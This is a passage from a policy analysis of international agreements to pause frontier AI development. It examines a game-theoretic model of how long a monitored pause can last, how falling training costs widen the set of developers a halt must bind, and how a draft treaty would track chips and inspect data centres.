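Even setting the payoffs aside, a long agreement would have to tighten its inspection standards over time or schedule an earlier restart. An inspection system that takes ten months to uncover a breakout is fast enough on the first day of the pause. A year later, the follower would need only 8.6 months to draw level, so the same system would be too slow.

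### What moves the date

Gan varies the assumptions, mostly one at a time, with these results:

| Change to the main example | Last month in which the pause is sustainable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never sustainable |
| Restarting takes two months after a finding | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
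| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader would win 55% of control in a race | 10.8 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never sustainable |

At half the cost, the pause is sustainable for as long as the model applies, which is until month 31.8 of the planned 36. After that, the scheduled restart would come before a follower could catch up.

Matched safety research makes the pause itself more valuable. In Gan's simulations, it cuts the risk of catastrophe after a 36-month mutual pause by about a third. Applying the same cut to the game lowers the risk under cooperation from 10% to 6.8% and raises the payoff from 2.5 to 2.6. Breaking out becomes less tempting and each country is willing to spend more on monitoring, so a response window of 5.44 months is enough.

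The result for equal computing power is the most worrying for Plan A. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader relies on its own research, which doesn't slow down as the gap closes. It catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, more than either side will pay for. If monitoring cost half as much, the pause could at least begin, because a window of 3.45 months would then be enough. Plan A would deliberately narrow the gap between countries, which may be good for the balance of power but, in Gan's model, shortens the time available to respond to a breakout.

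The speed of AI progress has little effect on the date in Gan's model. The main example assumes that, at full speed, it takes 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Doubling this to 36 months while keeping the follower's catch-up time at a year moves the date only from month 18.9 to month 19.1.

### How much weight the date can bear

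Gan says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. The cost of monitoring is also invented. If it is halved, the agreement lasts for almost the whole pause, and if it is doubled, there is no pause at all. The model shows how the length of an agreement would depend on these quantities, but 18.9 months is only a worked example until someone can estimate them.

Deterrence in this model also leaves a lot to chance. At the start of the pause, the minimum monitoring would have only a 32% chance of catching a breakout in time. That is enough to deter a government that weighs expected payoffs as the model assumes, but it offers little protection against one that misjudges the odds. Even with the most monitoring the countries would accept, a breakout on the first day would have about a 51% chance of success. Keeping that chance below 10% would require about 0.19 findings a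 month, more than three times the maximum in the example.

The date also depends on the assumption that overtaking the leader, even briefly, is decisive. Gan's own simulation gives a reason to doubt this. If the follower breaks out on the first day and the leader waits out the full 36 months, the follower gets ahead, but it then has nobody to learn from and its own research is slow. The leader restarts and still reaches the final level first, at month 39.6. A breakout would therefore benefit this follower only if the temporary lead were useful in itself, perhaps for military purposes.

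Even on the first day, monitoring doesn't rule out a race. If each country expects the other to cheat, both do better by racing, however good the inspectors are. In effect, enough monitoring turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Gan's dates show when a pause could hold between countries that trust each other to keep it, but not how that trust would arise.

Greater danger makes cheating less attractive, as in the two-by-two games, but it also makes it harder to answer a breakout. If the chance of catastrophe when one country advances were above 34% instead of 20%, with everything else in the example unchanged, deterrence would require no monitoring. But when Gan replaces the game's risks with those from the simulations, where a race brings an 80% chance of catastrophe, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart. Its threat to restart is not credible until 6.1 months of safety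 research have made a race more survivable. At the baseline cost, the pause is sustainable only from then until month 10.4.

Plan A relies on a harsher response than restarting. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique by Forethought, a research group broadly sympathetic to the plan, argues that a government probably wouldn't carry it out. Destroying the cheat's data centres would prompt the cheat to destroy the other side's. Even that wouldn't be enough unless both sides' chip factories and robots were destroyed too, and by then those would be most of the physical economy. Presidents also change, and support for the pause might have faded. *Agreements Have a Clock* assumes that findings are public and true. Real evidence would often be disputed, and *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A has no procedure for settling disagreements before the destruction starts.

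### Computing power as dry tinder

The window shrinks because the agreement lets computing power keep growing while AI capability is paused, and negotiators could change that. If computing power also stopped growing, the follower's catch-up time in Gan's main example would stay the same throughout the pause.

According to Forethought, Plan A holds back software from about 2030 but lets the world's computing power grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, about five times faster. If the deal collapsed in 2040, an explosion that would once have taken a year might take about a day. A response window of months would then be far too optimistic. The AI Futures Project acknowledges this problem and calls the unused computing power "dry tinder".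 It therefore proposed that each side be able to destroy the other's computing power.

Forethought leans towards starting instead with a ban on new computing power and chip factories, while allowing slow progress in software. This would remove most of the tinder. The drawbacks are that software advances leak more easily to secret projects, and that larger models with readable reasoning are probably safer than smaller ones that reason in ways people can't follow. Forethought is unsure which approach is safer overall, but argues that adding computing power later is easier than persuading people to destroy it.

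Gan's date is also hard to apply directly to Plan A. From 2034 to 2040, the plan's computing power would double only every one to three years, rather than every six months, so the window would shrink more slowly. But Plan A pauses at the level of top human experts, close to where Gan's model ends. The pause in Gan's model begins earlier, when AI can automate machine learning engineering. A secret programme starting from Plan A's higher level could be much faster.

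### If the agreement starts late

In Gan's model, the time limit on a pause starts running on the day both countries stop. Growth in computing power before then doesn't use up that time in the same way, because the leader is still advancing and the follower has further to go. When both countries race at full speed in Gan's calibration, the follower's catch-up time stays at or above 9.9 months until the leader finishes, well above the 6.89 months that a pause requires. On these numbers, two countries could race for a year and still have enough time to begin a monitored pause, though with less to spare than if they had stopped sooner.

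This counts against reading the model as evidence that delay alone produces lock-in. Delay would prevent an agreement from starting only if conditions changed in the meantime, for example if the follower built up its own computing power or secret programmes became more expensive to detect. Some of these changes are reversible, since cheaper monitoring could make an agreement possible again.

The leader could also use up the time by slowing down alone. One of the better unilateral policies in Gan's simulations limits capability research to 5% of the leader's computing power and devotes 25% to safety. It lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 41%, but the catch-up time falls as low as 4.5 months. If the two countries tried to begin a pause at that point, the main example's monitoring budget wouldn't be enough to deter a breakout. The AI Futures Project is more hopeful about slowing down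 first. It argues that China might follow suit because it also wants AI to be safe, and that the experience of slowing down at home would help set up an international regime later.

Gan's game has only two countries, and each can monitor the other. A third developer capable of reaching the frontier could stay outside the agreement, unmonitored, and overtake both countries while they were paused, however well they deterred each other.

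## Falling costs and the number of developers a halt must bind

A developer outside an agreement matters only if it can afford to train a model near the frontier. Matching an existing model gets cheaper each year, so a long halt might have to bind more and more companies, and eventually small groups that no government is watching. But the best models keep getting more expensive to build, and so far only a handful of companies, nearly all American or Chinese, have built them. Falling costs are therefore a serious problem for a ban that must last decades, but a much smaller one for a stop of a year or two by today's leaders.

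### How fast the same capability gets cheaper

Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, attribute falls like this to cheaper chips and better algorithms. AI chip performance per dollar doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, which would explain only a fourfold fall over four years. Most of the argument about how long a halt could last is therefore about algorithms.

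The most widely cited estimate for language models is that the computing power needed for a given level of performance falls about threefold a year. It comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), a study led by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. The study used more than 200 evaluations from 2012 to 2023, which measured how well language models predicted the next piece of a text. It fitted an equation that relates a model's error to its number of parameters and the amount of data it learned from. The equation treats better algorithms as multiplying both quantities by a factor that grows every year. The study found that the computing power needed halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months, equivalent to falling by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 a year.

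Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrive at about six times a year. They combine 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single scale of capability. A model's place on the scale is k log F + b, where F is the FLOP used in training, k is how much extra computing helps, and b is the quality of the algorithms. They estimate the rate of progress as follows:

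1. Models in the same family share a training recipe, so they have the same b, and comparing small ones with large ones gives k. Three of Meta's Llama families, with four models each, give an average k of 0.168.
2. With k known, b can be worked out for any model whose training FLOP is known. Among the leading models, b rises by 0.297 a year.
3. That rise is worth as much as multiplying F by e^(0.297/0.168), which is about 6.

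The first step is the weak one, because the whole estimate depends on 12 models. Taken separately, the three families give annual rates of 4x, 5x and 20x, and their margins of error span 1x to 50x.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses a simpler method and gets a much higher estimate. Its author, Aaron Scher, also worked on MIRI's draft treaty. Scher takes a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks. For each score, he lists the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and draws a line through them. The compute needed to reach a given score falls 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold on a weighted average of the lines. Scher's best guess is 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 200-fold.

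### Why the estimates differ

The studies partly measure different things. The 2024 study covers only pretraining, so it leaves out the gains developers have since made from further training, including training models to reason at length before answering. The 2025 study by Ho and colleagues includes some of those gains but excludes models identified as distilled from stronger ones. Scher includes distilled models because followers will use whatever help they can get.

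Scher also measures catch-up, meaning how quickly somebody matches an existing model with less computing power. This differs from how much algorithmic improvements help the leader advance. Catch-up is more relevant for counting the developers a halt must bind, since it makes no difference whether a newcomer saved money through an original idea or by copying.

But catch-up figures can exaggerate efficiency gains if the first company to reach a level used far more computing than it needed. xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, according to an estimate that Epoch AI labels speculative. Sixteen days later, Alibaba released a version of Qwen3 that scored within two points of it on Epoch's capability index with about a hundredth of the training compute. Algorithms did not improve a hundredfold in those 16 days. One of Scher's lines, which falls 30,000-fold a year,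 has a similar early outlier.

Scher reran the analysis without suspicious models, and the median stayed at 16. He also offers a check that doesn't depend on fitting lines to several models. One of Alibaba's smaller Qwen3 models outperformed the larger Qwen2.5-72B about seven and a half months later, with about a tenth of the training compute. But it costs more to run because it writes much more text before answering, so some of the apparent saving is a shift in cost from training to use. A commenter on Scher's post raised this objection and added that newer models are more likely to have been tuned to the benchmarks, but still forecast a 13-fold fall over the following year.

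Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by a contributor to the earlier studies, reviews all these estimates and settles on an efficiency gain of about 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. It describes the evidence as poor. The statistical models falsely assume that all companies have equally good algorithms at any given time, and correcting for this might make progress as much as nine times slower in one of them. The essay also describes its best guess as hard to believe when applied to the past. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after OpenAI's GPT-2, so at 10 times a year it should be about a million times more efficient, yet the two have fairly similar designs.

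One explanation is that much of the gain came from better training data, including data written by other models. Another is that some improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older design it replaced. According to Epoch's account of the experiments, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If the trend continues, it would be over 20,000 times as efficient at 10²³ FLOP. That estimate extrapolates far beyond the largest experiments, which used around 10¹⁸ FLOP. If it is roughly right, developers with little hardware have gained much less from better algorithms than the headline rates suggest.

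### From 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ FLOP

Suppose a model takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today. That is somewhat more than Epoch's estimate for GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of August 2025. If the requirement falls r-fold each year, it drops to a hundredth of that, 10²⁴ FLOP, after ln(100)/ln(r) years:

| Yearly fall in training compute | Years until 10²⁴ FLOP is enough | FLOP needed after five years |
|---|---|---|
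| 3 times | 4.2 | 4 × 10²³ |
| 6 times | 2.6 | 1 × 10²² |
| 10 times | 2.0 | 1 × 10²¹ |
| 16 times | 1.7 | 1 × 10²⁰ |
| 60 times | 1.1 | 1 × 10¹⁷ |

Epoch estimates that training DeepSeek-V3.2, a leading Chinese model of December 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Any company that can train a model like that could also do several training runs of 10²⁴ FLOP.

The last column gives reason to doubt that the fastest rates hold over long periods. It is very hard to believe that 10¹⁷ operations, which a single high-end AI chip can do in a few minutes, will be enough to train a model as capable as GPT-5 in 2030. None of Scher's lines covers more than two and a half years, and several cover less than one. They may describe how quickly savings come just after someone reaches a new level of capability, before the easy ones run out.

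All these rates also come from a period when companies were racing and learning from ever larger training runs, so a halt would probably lower them. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review by a University of Chicago team that found the largest past advances needed a lot of computing to develop and validate. If that is still true, a limit on large experiments would also delay the discoveries that make the limit easier to evade.

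Freezing the size of training runs would slow capability gains but not stop them. Ho and colleagues (2025) estimate that with training compute held constant, better algorithms alone would raise capability by about 0.3 units a year, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. The frontier has been rising by about 0.55 units a year, so on the central figures a freeze would leave progress at a little over half its usual speed. To hold capability constant, the permitted size of training runs would have to shrink every year as algorithms improved.

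### Open weights and distillation

Most organisations that want a capable model can download an open-weight one instead of training their own. Epoch AI calculated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch had estimated a lag of about three months in October 2025, so the gap was not closing on this measure.

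The lag seems to be somewhat longer for hacking skills. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. The model did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, on narrow tasks, and about as well as Opus 4.5, from November 2025, on longer simulated attacks. That puts it four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models AISI had tested earlier. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 to be probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. For its successor, GLM-5.3, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months.

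The true gap in general capability may be wider than four months. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, compares public benchmarks with private ones, which developers can't easily train for, and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, notes that the usual tests run every model in a simple, standard set-up instead of the coding tools that companies train their models to use. Given both points, four to eight months is a reasonable guess.

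This lag is how long governments have, after a capability first appears in a closed model, before somebody is likely to publish a model that has it. After publication, a ban on possessing the capability is practically unenforceable. But not many companies are in a position to decide whether to publish such a model. The strongest open-weight models in Epoch's May data came from Chinese firms such as Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek. An agreement that stopped a few companies from publishing could lengthen the lag considerably without controlling the people who download models.

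Distillation is harder to prevent, because a developer needs only access to a stronger model's answers. Epoch AI cites the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capability of Google's language model BERT with 3% of BERT's training compute. Estimates of training compute usually count only the smaller model, which makes the follower look more efficient than it would have been on its own. ChinaTalk's estimate that Chinese developers would be about twice as far behind without such help suggests that a good part of the measured catch-up depends on having a leader to copy.

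Epoch notes that distillation makes it cheaper to reach an existing capability but doesn't give a developer access to higher ones. Followers would therefore get less help from distillation as they caught up with a leader that had stopped, as in Gan's model.

### Who can train near the frontier

The number of developers a halt must bind depends on the capability threshold it sets. Epoch's data from May 2026 include at least the following developers with a model at or above each score. GPT-5 scores 150, and the highest score is about 159.

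| Score | American developers | Chinese developers |
|---|---|---|
| 155 | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta | – |
| 150 | The same four | Moonshot, Alibaba |
| 146 | The same four and xAI | Moonshot, Alibaba, Z.ai, DeepSeek |

At least four companies had reached a level near the very top, six had reached GPT-5's level and nine had reached a level slightly below it. These are minimum counts, and the scores are uncertain by several points, so a company could easily belong one row higher or lower. A high score also doesn't prove that a company could have trained its model without a stronger one to learn from. Still, lowering the threshold by nine points more than doubled the number of companies, and the best models had taken only about ten months to gain those nine points.

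Most of the world's AI computing capacity is in the United States and China. Pilz and his co-authors think that a small number of cloud companies probably own a large share of it. A halt on the largest training runs would therefore depend mainly on two governments, at least at first, and they would have few companies to supervise. This gives some reason to doubt that the number of developers already makes a halt infeasible.

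### Wider access and a lasting lead

Matching an old model has become cheaper, while building the best new one has become more expensive. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in cloud computing in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price. In 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million, about twenty times the GPT-3 figure.

Pilz and colleagues model how falling costs affect developers. In their model, the performance a developer gets depends on how much it spends on computing, and the performance a given sum buys rises over time. This has two effects at once. The "access effect" is that reaching a fixed level of performance takes less money, so more developers can reach it. The "performance effect" is that the same money buys a better model, which benefits the biggest spenders too.

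They illustrate this with a capability called X, which a large company trying to advance the frontier gets first. Later a medium-sized company can afford it, and eventually an individual can. By then the large company has capabilities well beyond X. If it also increases its spending and keeps its best algorithms secret, as leading companies have tended to do, its advantage can grow even while X spreads to everyone.

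A leader can use its better models for defence, for example to find and fix software flaws before weaker models exploit them. But Pilz and his co-authors warn that some fields, perhaps including biology, favour the attacker, so a superior model might not protect anyone from a weaker one that can help design a pathogen. The danger then depends on what the weaker model can do, regardless of how far it trails the leader.

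The leader's advantage also shrinks when performance hits a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, leaving a leader almost nothing more to gain. The access effect continues, so everyone else catches up. A halt would impose such a ceiling by law. The leaders would stop at it, and each year more developers would reach a level just below it.

### Which kind of halt cheaper training undermines

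A halt can cap the frontier by stopping anyone from building a model better than the best existing one, or it can permanently forbid a fixed capability, such as the ability to design a pandemic virus, whether or not any model has it yet. At first, a cap has to bind only the developers who could afford to build a better model than any that exists. The rising cost of the best models keeps that group small. Open weights and distillation do little to weaken the cap because they spread capabilities that already exist.

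Falling costs weaken a permanent ban much more than a temporary halt, because a permanent ban has to bind everyone who could afford to develop the capability, and that group keeps growing as long as algorithms and chips improve. If closed models already have the capability, open-weight releases could defeat the ban within months. The ban would last longer if nobody had built the capability yet, because there would be no weights to download and no existing model to train a copy from.

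A cap with no end date gradually becomes a permanent ban, because the cap stays fixed while the cost of exceeding it falls. Pilz and his co-authors similarly think a coordinated pause is probably effective only while few developers have the dangerous capability. They say a long pause might need worldwide coordination and strict oversight of computing power, and that even then full control "may remain an elusive goal".

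How long the change takes depends on how much research continues. Suppose that, with today's algorithms, a dangerous capability requires 1,000 times as much computing as the largest training run that somebody could hide from inspectors. If the requirement falls sixfold a year, a hidden run could reach the capability after 3.9 years. If restrictions on research and large experiments slowed the fall to twofold a year, reaching it would take ten years. If developers raced for another two years at the sixfold rate before stopping, the requirement would fall by a factor of 36. Even if it then fell only twofold a year, the halt could hold for less than five years instead of ten.

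## Whether a halt could be enforced

How long a halt could hold depends on how large a training run somebody could hide, which is partly an engineering question. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, gives the most detailed answer. Scher and colleagues, who wrote it in late 2025, think it would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it then, though they concede that the political will was missing. Their optimism deserves some suspicion because they want a halt, but the draft is specific enough to check.

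### What the draft would forbid

The main limits apply to the total computing used in a training run:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Under 10²² FLOP | No oversight |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer submits its code and data first, and American and Chinese inspectors must both approve |
| Over 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited, with possible exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |

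A lower limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of existing models. By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models were above the 10²⁴ FLOP threshold, many of them with published weights. Governments can't stop people from running those, but they could stop anyone from upgrading them on a large scale.

The ban starts at about a third of the computing used to train DeepSeek-V3. Scher and colleagues set it that low because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and because they expected algorithms to improve before any agreement took effect. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a developer could by now match DeepSeek-V3 without exceeding the limit.

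The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council, where each would have a veto, and a technical body would handle the daily work. Members could keep buying and using AI chips under supervision, but non-members would get neither chips nor the machines that make them. Members would first impose sanctions on a violator and could go as far as sabotage or air strikes on data centres.

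The draft also outlines four stages leading to the ban. The two governments would first issue a joint declaration and begin tracking chips. They would then exchange confidential yearly reports and warn each other of large training runs. In the third stage they would test inspection methods while negotiating the limits, and the ban would begin in the fourth. No stage has a date, and frontier training could continue through the first three.

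### Finding the chips

Under the draft, every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to sit in a declared facility open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Bigger clusters are much faster, but they are also easier to find:

| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Target for registering it | Difficulty of finding it |
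|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 | Easy |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 | Probably easy |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Unclear |
| 100 | 4 months | Day 100 | Becoming difficult |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Difficult |

The treaty text gives governments 120 days to collect every covered cluster, but the timetable in its appendix allows two years for the smallest ones. Governments would find clusters through compulsory declarations, sales records, electricity use and interviews with the technicians who build data centres. Inspectors might visit every aluminium smelter, because smelters use enough power to hide a data centre's consumption.

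*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a 2024 survey by Scher and Lisa Thiergart, is more pessimistic about hidden sites. It warns that a state could probably conceal AI chips among ordinary computers or build a secret data centre. Running 100,000 H100s takes about 130 megawatts, which the reactors on some aircraft carriers can supply, so even a large site might not need the public grid.

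The disagreement matters because a fairly small site could carry out a large training run. At the speeds in the table, 10,000 hidden H100s would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about four months, more than Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking the chips from the factory onwards, instead of relying on satellites and spies to find buildings.

### Why chip factories are a choke point

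Very few companies can make an advanced AI chip. Nvidia designs the vast majority of them. Taiwan's TSMC has around 90% of the market for making the most advanced processors, and probably only two or three of its plants support the process that most AI chips use. Those plants need extreme ultraviolet lithography machines to print the finest circuit patterns, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, a market that SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron dominate.

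Inspectors could count new AI chips as they left the small number of factories that make them. They could tell AI chips from phone chips by their memory and specialised circuits, so the rest of the electronics industry could carry on much as before. Scher and Thiergart think that control over key chipmaking machines could prevent secret chip production for years.

China is a partial exception because it is building its own supply chain. Taiwan's status would also complicate any treaty with Beijing, although Taiwan already accepts international nuclear inspections under a separate arrangement, without being a party to the underlying treaty.

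The choke point offers much less control over chips that have already left the factory. Scher and colleagues think that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even 100,000 of them, gathered in one place, could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in 12 days. AI chips typically last only a few years, so an untracked stock would become less useful over time if nobody could replenish it. Hidden chips would therefore pose the greatest risk in the early years of a halt.

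### Checking what the chips are doing

Once inspectors have found the chips, they have to distinguish training from inference (running a finished model). One method is to arrange the chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to everything outside. A group can still answer users' questions, because text contains little data. But training a large model across many groups becomes impractical, because they would have to keep exchanging enormous numbers of adjustments to the model's weights.

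Inspectors could check the cables with visits and cameras, without seeing a company's code. Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the most effective methods if governments needed one soon. It would interfere with some legitimate uses, such as generating video, and better techniques for training across slow connections could defeat it.

A second method is to audit the work itself. The operator keeps a record of each job, and inspectors repeat small, selected parts of it in a data centre that both sides trust. If the results match, the inspectors count those chip-hours as verified. They then add up the verified hours and check whether the remaining hours would be enough for a prohibited run. The main difficulty is building a data centre that both sides trust not to leak their secrets.

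A third approach places a secure processor beside the chip to monitor its work, with both sealed in a case that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. Governments could then supervise chips remotely and change the rules without replacing the hardware.

Sorted by readiness, the main methods look like this:

| Readiness | Method | Estimated time to design and set up |
|---|---|---|
| Usable now | Chip registers, on-site counts, factory inspections | Under 1 year |
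| Usable now | Satellite images, interviews, informants | Under 1 year |
| In development | Limits on connections between chips | 1–2 years |
| In development | Chips that report their location | 2–4 years |
| In development | Repeating parts of declared jobs | 1–5 years |
| In development | Sealed secure processors | 2–5 years |
| Speculative | Blocking the mathematical operations that training uses | 2–15 years, if possible at all |
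| Speculative | AI inspectors that both sides trust | Depends on future AI |

The times are estimates by Scher and Thiergart, who have low confidence in most of them. Scher and Thiergart assume that governments worldwide would act as urgently as the United States did after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The estimates date from November 2024, so some of the quicker tools could exist by now if anyone had seriously pursued them. About a year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on controls built into chips. A halt that began soon would have to rely on inspecting data centres in person, which is politically harder than remote monitoring but needs no new technology.

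### Limits on research

To stop better algorithms from undoing the limits on hardware, the draft restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, training across scattered machines, and more efficient AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, could continue as long as it didn't advance general capabilities.

Governments would interview researchers, follow where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and that perhaps a few hundred people are critical to frontier development. That is a manageable number to watch, but about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have basic technical knowledge of the field.

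The American legal precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes certain nuclear information secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen. Courts have not settled whether this is compatible with free speech. The government sued in 1979 to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an account of how hydrogen bombs work, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. A law against publishing training methods would probably face the same free speech challenge, and far more people would have a reason to bring it.

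The scheme is weakest at detecting small research efforts. A large secret project needs chips, power and many staff, any of which might reveal it, but a few people looking for a new approach to AI need only ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues admit that intelligence agencies could miss them.

### What would defeat enforcement

If the computing needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, the smallest cluster that needs monitoring shrinks just as fast. A limit of 16 H100s would have to drop to one after about two and a half years. Eventually inspectors would have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt this is possible and think it would be wrong even if it were.

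A sudden advance might come without the warning that steady progress would give. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computing needed about sevenfold, equal to nearly two years of average progress. They also accept that their agreement would fail if somebody found a way to build superintelligence with little computing.

Another weakness is that the draft treaty mainly controls training, on the assumption that running today's models is safe. If a model can do much of the work of AI research, its owner could use permitted inference to find algorithms that the treaty forbids people to look for. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues judged that existing models weren't obviously capable of this. The best models have improved considerably since, so a halt agreed now might already need some control over what people use existing models for, and nobody knows how hard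 that would be.

Their answer to "Why not wait and pause later?" is based on these weaknesses. Since nobody can predict when a dangerous capability will appear, a government that waits for clear danger may act only after someone has trained the dangerous model. It would then have to police the use of AI as well as its training, with much more intrusive inspections. In the meantime, chips would spread, and governments that had recognized AI's military importance might build the large secret facilities that probably didn't exist in 2025.

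This is a good argument that delay makes enforcement harder, but it doesn't establish a date after which enforcement fails. Most of this damage would be gradual, though the release of a dangerous open-weight model would be an exception.

### Could anyone inspect a superpower?

The treaty text gives sceptics plenty of reason to doubt that a halt could be enforced. Inspectors can demand entry to a suspicious site within 24 hours, in what is called a challenge inspection, only if the Executive Council approves unanimously. The Council's first members are the United States and China, so each could veto an inspection of its own territory. The draft also allows lighter checks at sensitive military and intelligence sites, where a government would be most likely to hide a project.

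The reply is that the two powers wouldn't depend on the Council, and that a veto there would itself look suspicious. Each power would keep its own intelligence operation and receive all the technical body's data. Informants would get legal protection and an offer of asylum, and a secret project large enough to matter would employ many people who might talk, especially if they feared what they were building. Cheating would still be possible, and we can only guess whether these checks would give each side enough confidence to keep to a halt, since nobody has tried them on AI at this scale.

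Others object that such a treaty would concentrate power dangerously. The two founding governments could amend it without the other members' consent, decide which medium-sized models anyone may train, and keep lists of researchers. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse these powers, and propose narrow mandates and transparency as safeguards. They argue that racing would be worse, because a successful race could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of superintelligence. This argument is persuasive if superintelligence is close, but weaker for someone who thinks it is decades away or impossible, since they would be accepting surveillance for very little benefit.

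The draft is also criticized as too lenient because it leaves the chips in place. A country that openly broke the agreement could therefore start training almost at once. If the chips and their supply chain were destroyed, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues keep the chips because they expect monitoring to work and because people benefit from existing AI.

### How the way out affects the way in

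A government is more likely to join a halt if it can see how the halt might end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a 2026 paper by Lennart Finke, compares possible conditions for relaxing a limit on training. An agreement with no such condition does little to preserve national sovereignty, which Finke expects governments to value highly because their views on AI may change quickly. Governments that feel trapped are also more likely to cheat.

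The conditions for lifting a halt that best track the danger are hard to specify. Finke considers relaxing the halt depending on progress in safety research, perhaps as judged by a council of experts, but governments may not want to be bound by the council's opinion. A fixed expiry date is simple and familiar, but companies could spend the last months preparing to race. Waiting for a period without AI accidents would give anyone who wanted to prolong the halt a reason to cause an accident.

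Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the members couldn't agree on these, they could extend the halt by two years or end it. A country could also leave after extraordinary events with four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest-built frontier data centre took to construct. This exit clause is meant to let members respond if an outsider starts to catch up.

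Under the MIRI draft, a departing country must give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large AI clusters and chipmaking equipment. It would still face sabotage or attack if it then tried to build superintelligence. These terms make a sudden exit much less dangerous for everyone else, but the United States would have to accept that it could leave only by giving up most of its AI industry. Finke's terms are easier to sign but also much easier to escape, because a government that wanted to race again could refuse to agree to anything in year five.

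Finke's five years would also need research limits like those in the draft. Otherwise, if efficiency tripled each year, a permitted run at the end could achieve as much as a run using about 240 times the computing at the start.

### How long enforcement would stay possible

Governments probably have the technical means to enforce a halt on the largest training runs today. They would need intrusive inspections, but the supply chain is narrow, the biggest sites are easy to find, and the basic methods already exist. Two governments could do most of the enforcement. The evidence that governments could sustain a halt for decades is much weaker, because they would have to suppress research that a handful of people could do in private.

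A rough calculation suggests how long a halt would remain enforceable if nobody prepared. Suppose the first model dangerous enough to justify a halt would need 100,000 H100s for four months with today's algorithms. Inspectors could easily find a cluster that size, but Scher and colleagues are not sure they could find one with 1,000 H100s. Better algorithms would reduce the requirement to 1,000 H100s in about four years if efficiency improves threefold annually, and in about two if it improves tenfold. If the dangerous model initially needs a hundred times as much computing, both periods double. Nobody knows the right starting figure, and a sudden advance could shorten any of these periods.

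Better tools could extend the period, but they also take time to build. Scher and colleagues expect secure controls on chips to take two to five years to develop and another one or two to fit to existing hardware. The fitting would be that quick only if governments already knew where the chips were. If work started now, the controls would be ready in three to seven years, which could be too late under the less favourable assumptions. A register of chips needs no new technology and would take less than a year to set up, but each year without one adds more chips that someone will have to find later.

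## Money, jobs and political influence as obstacles to stopping

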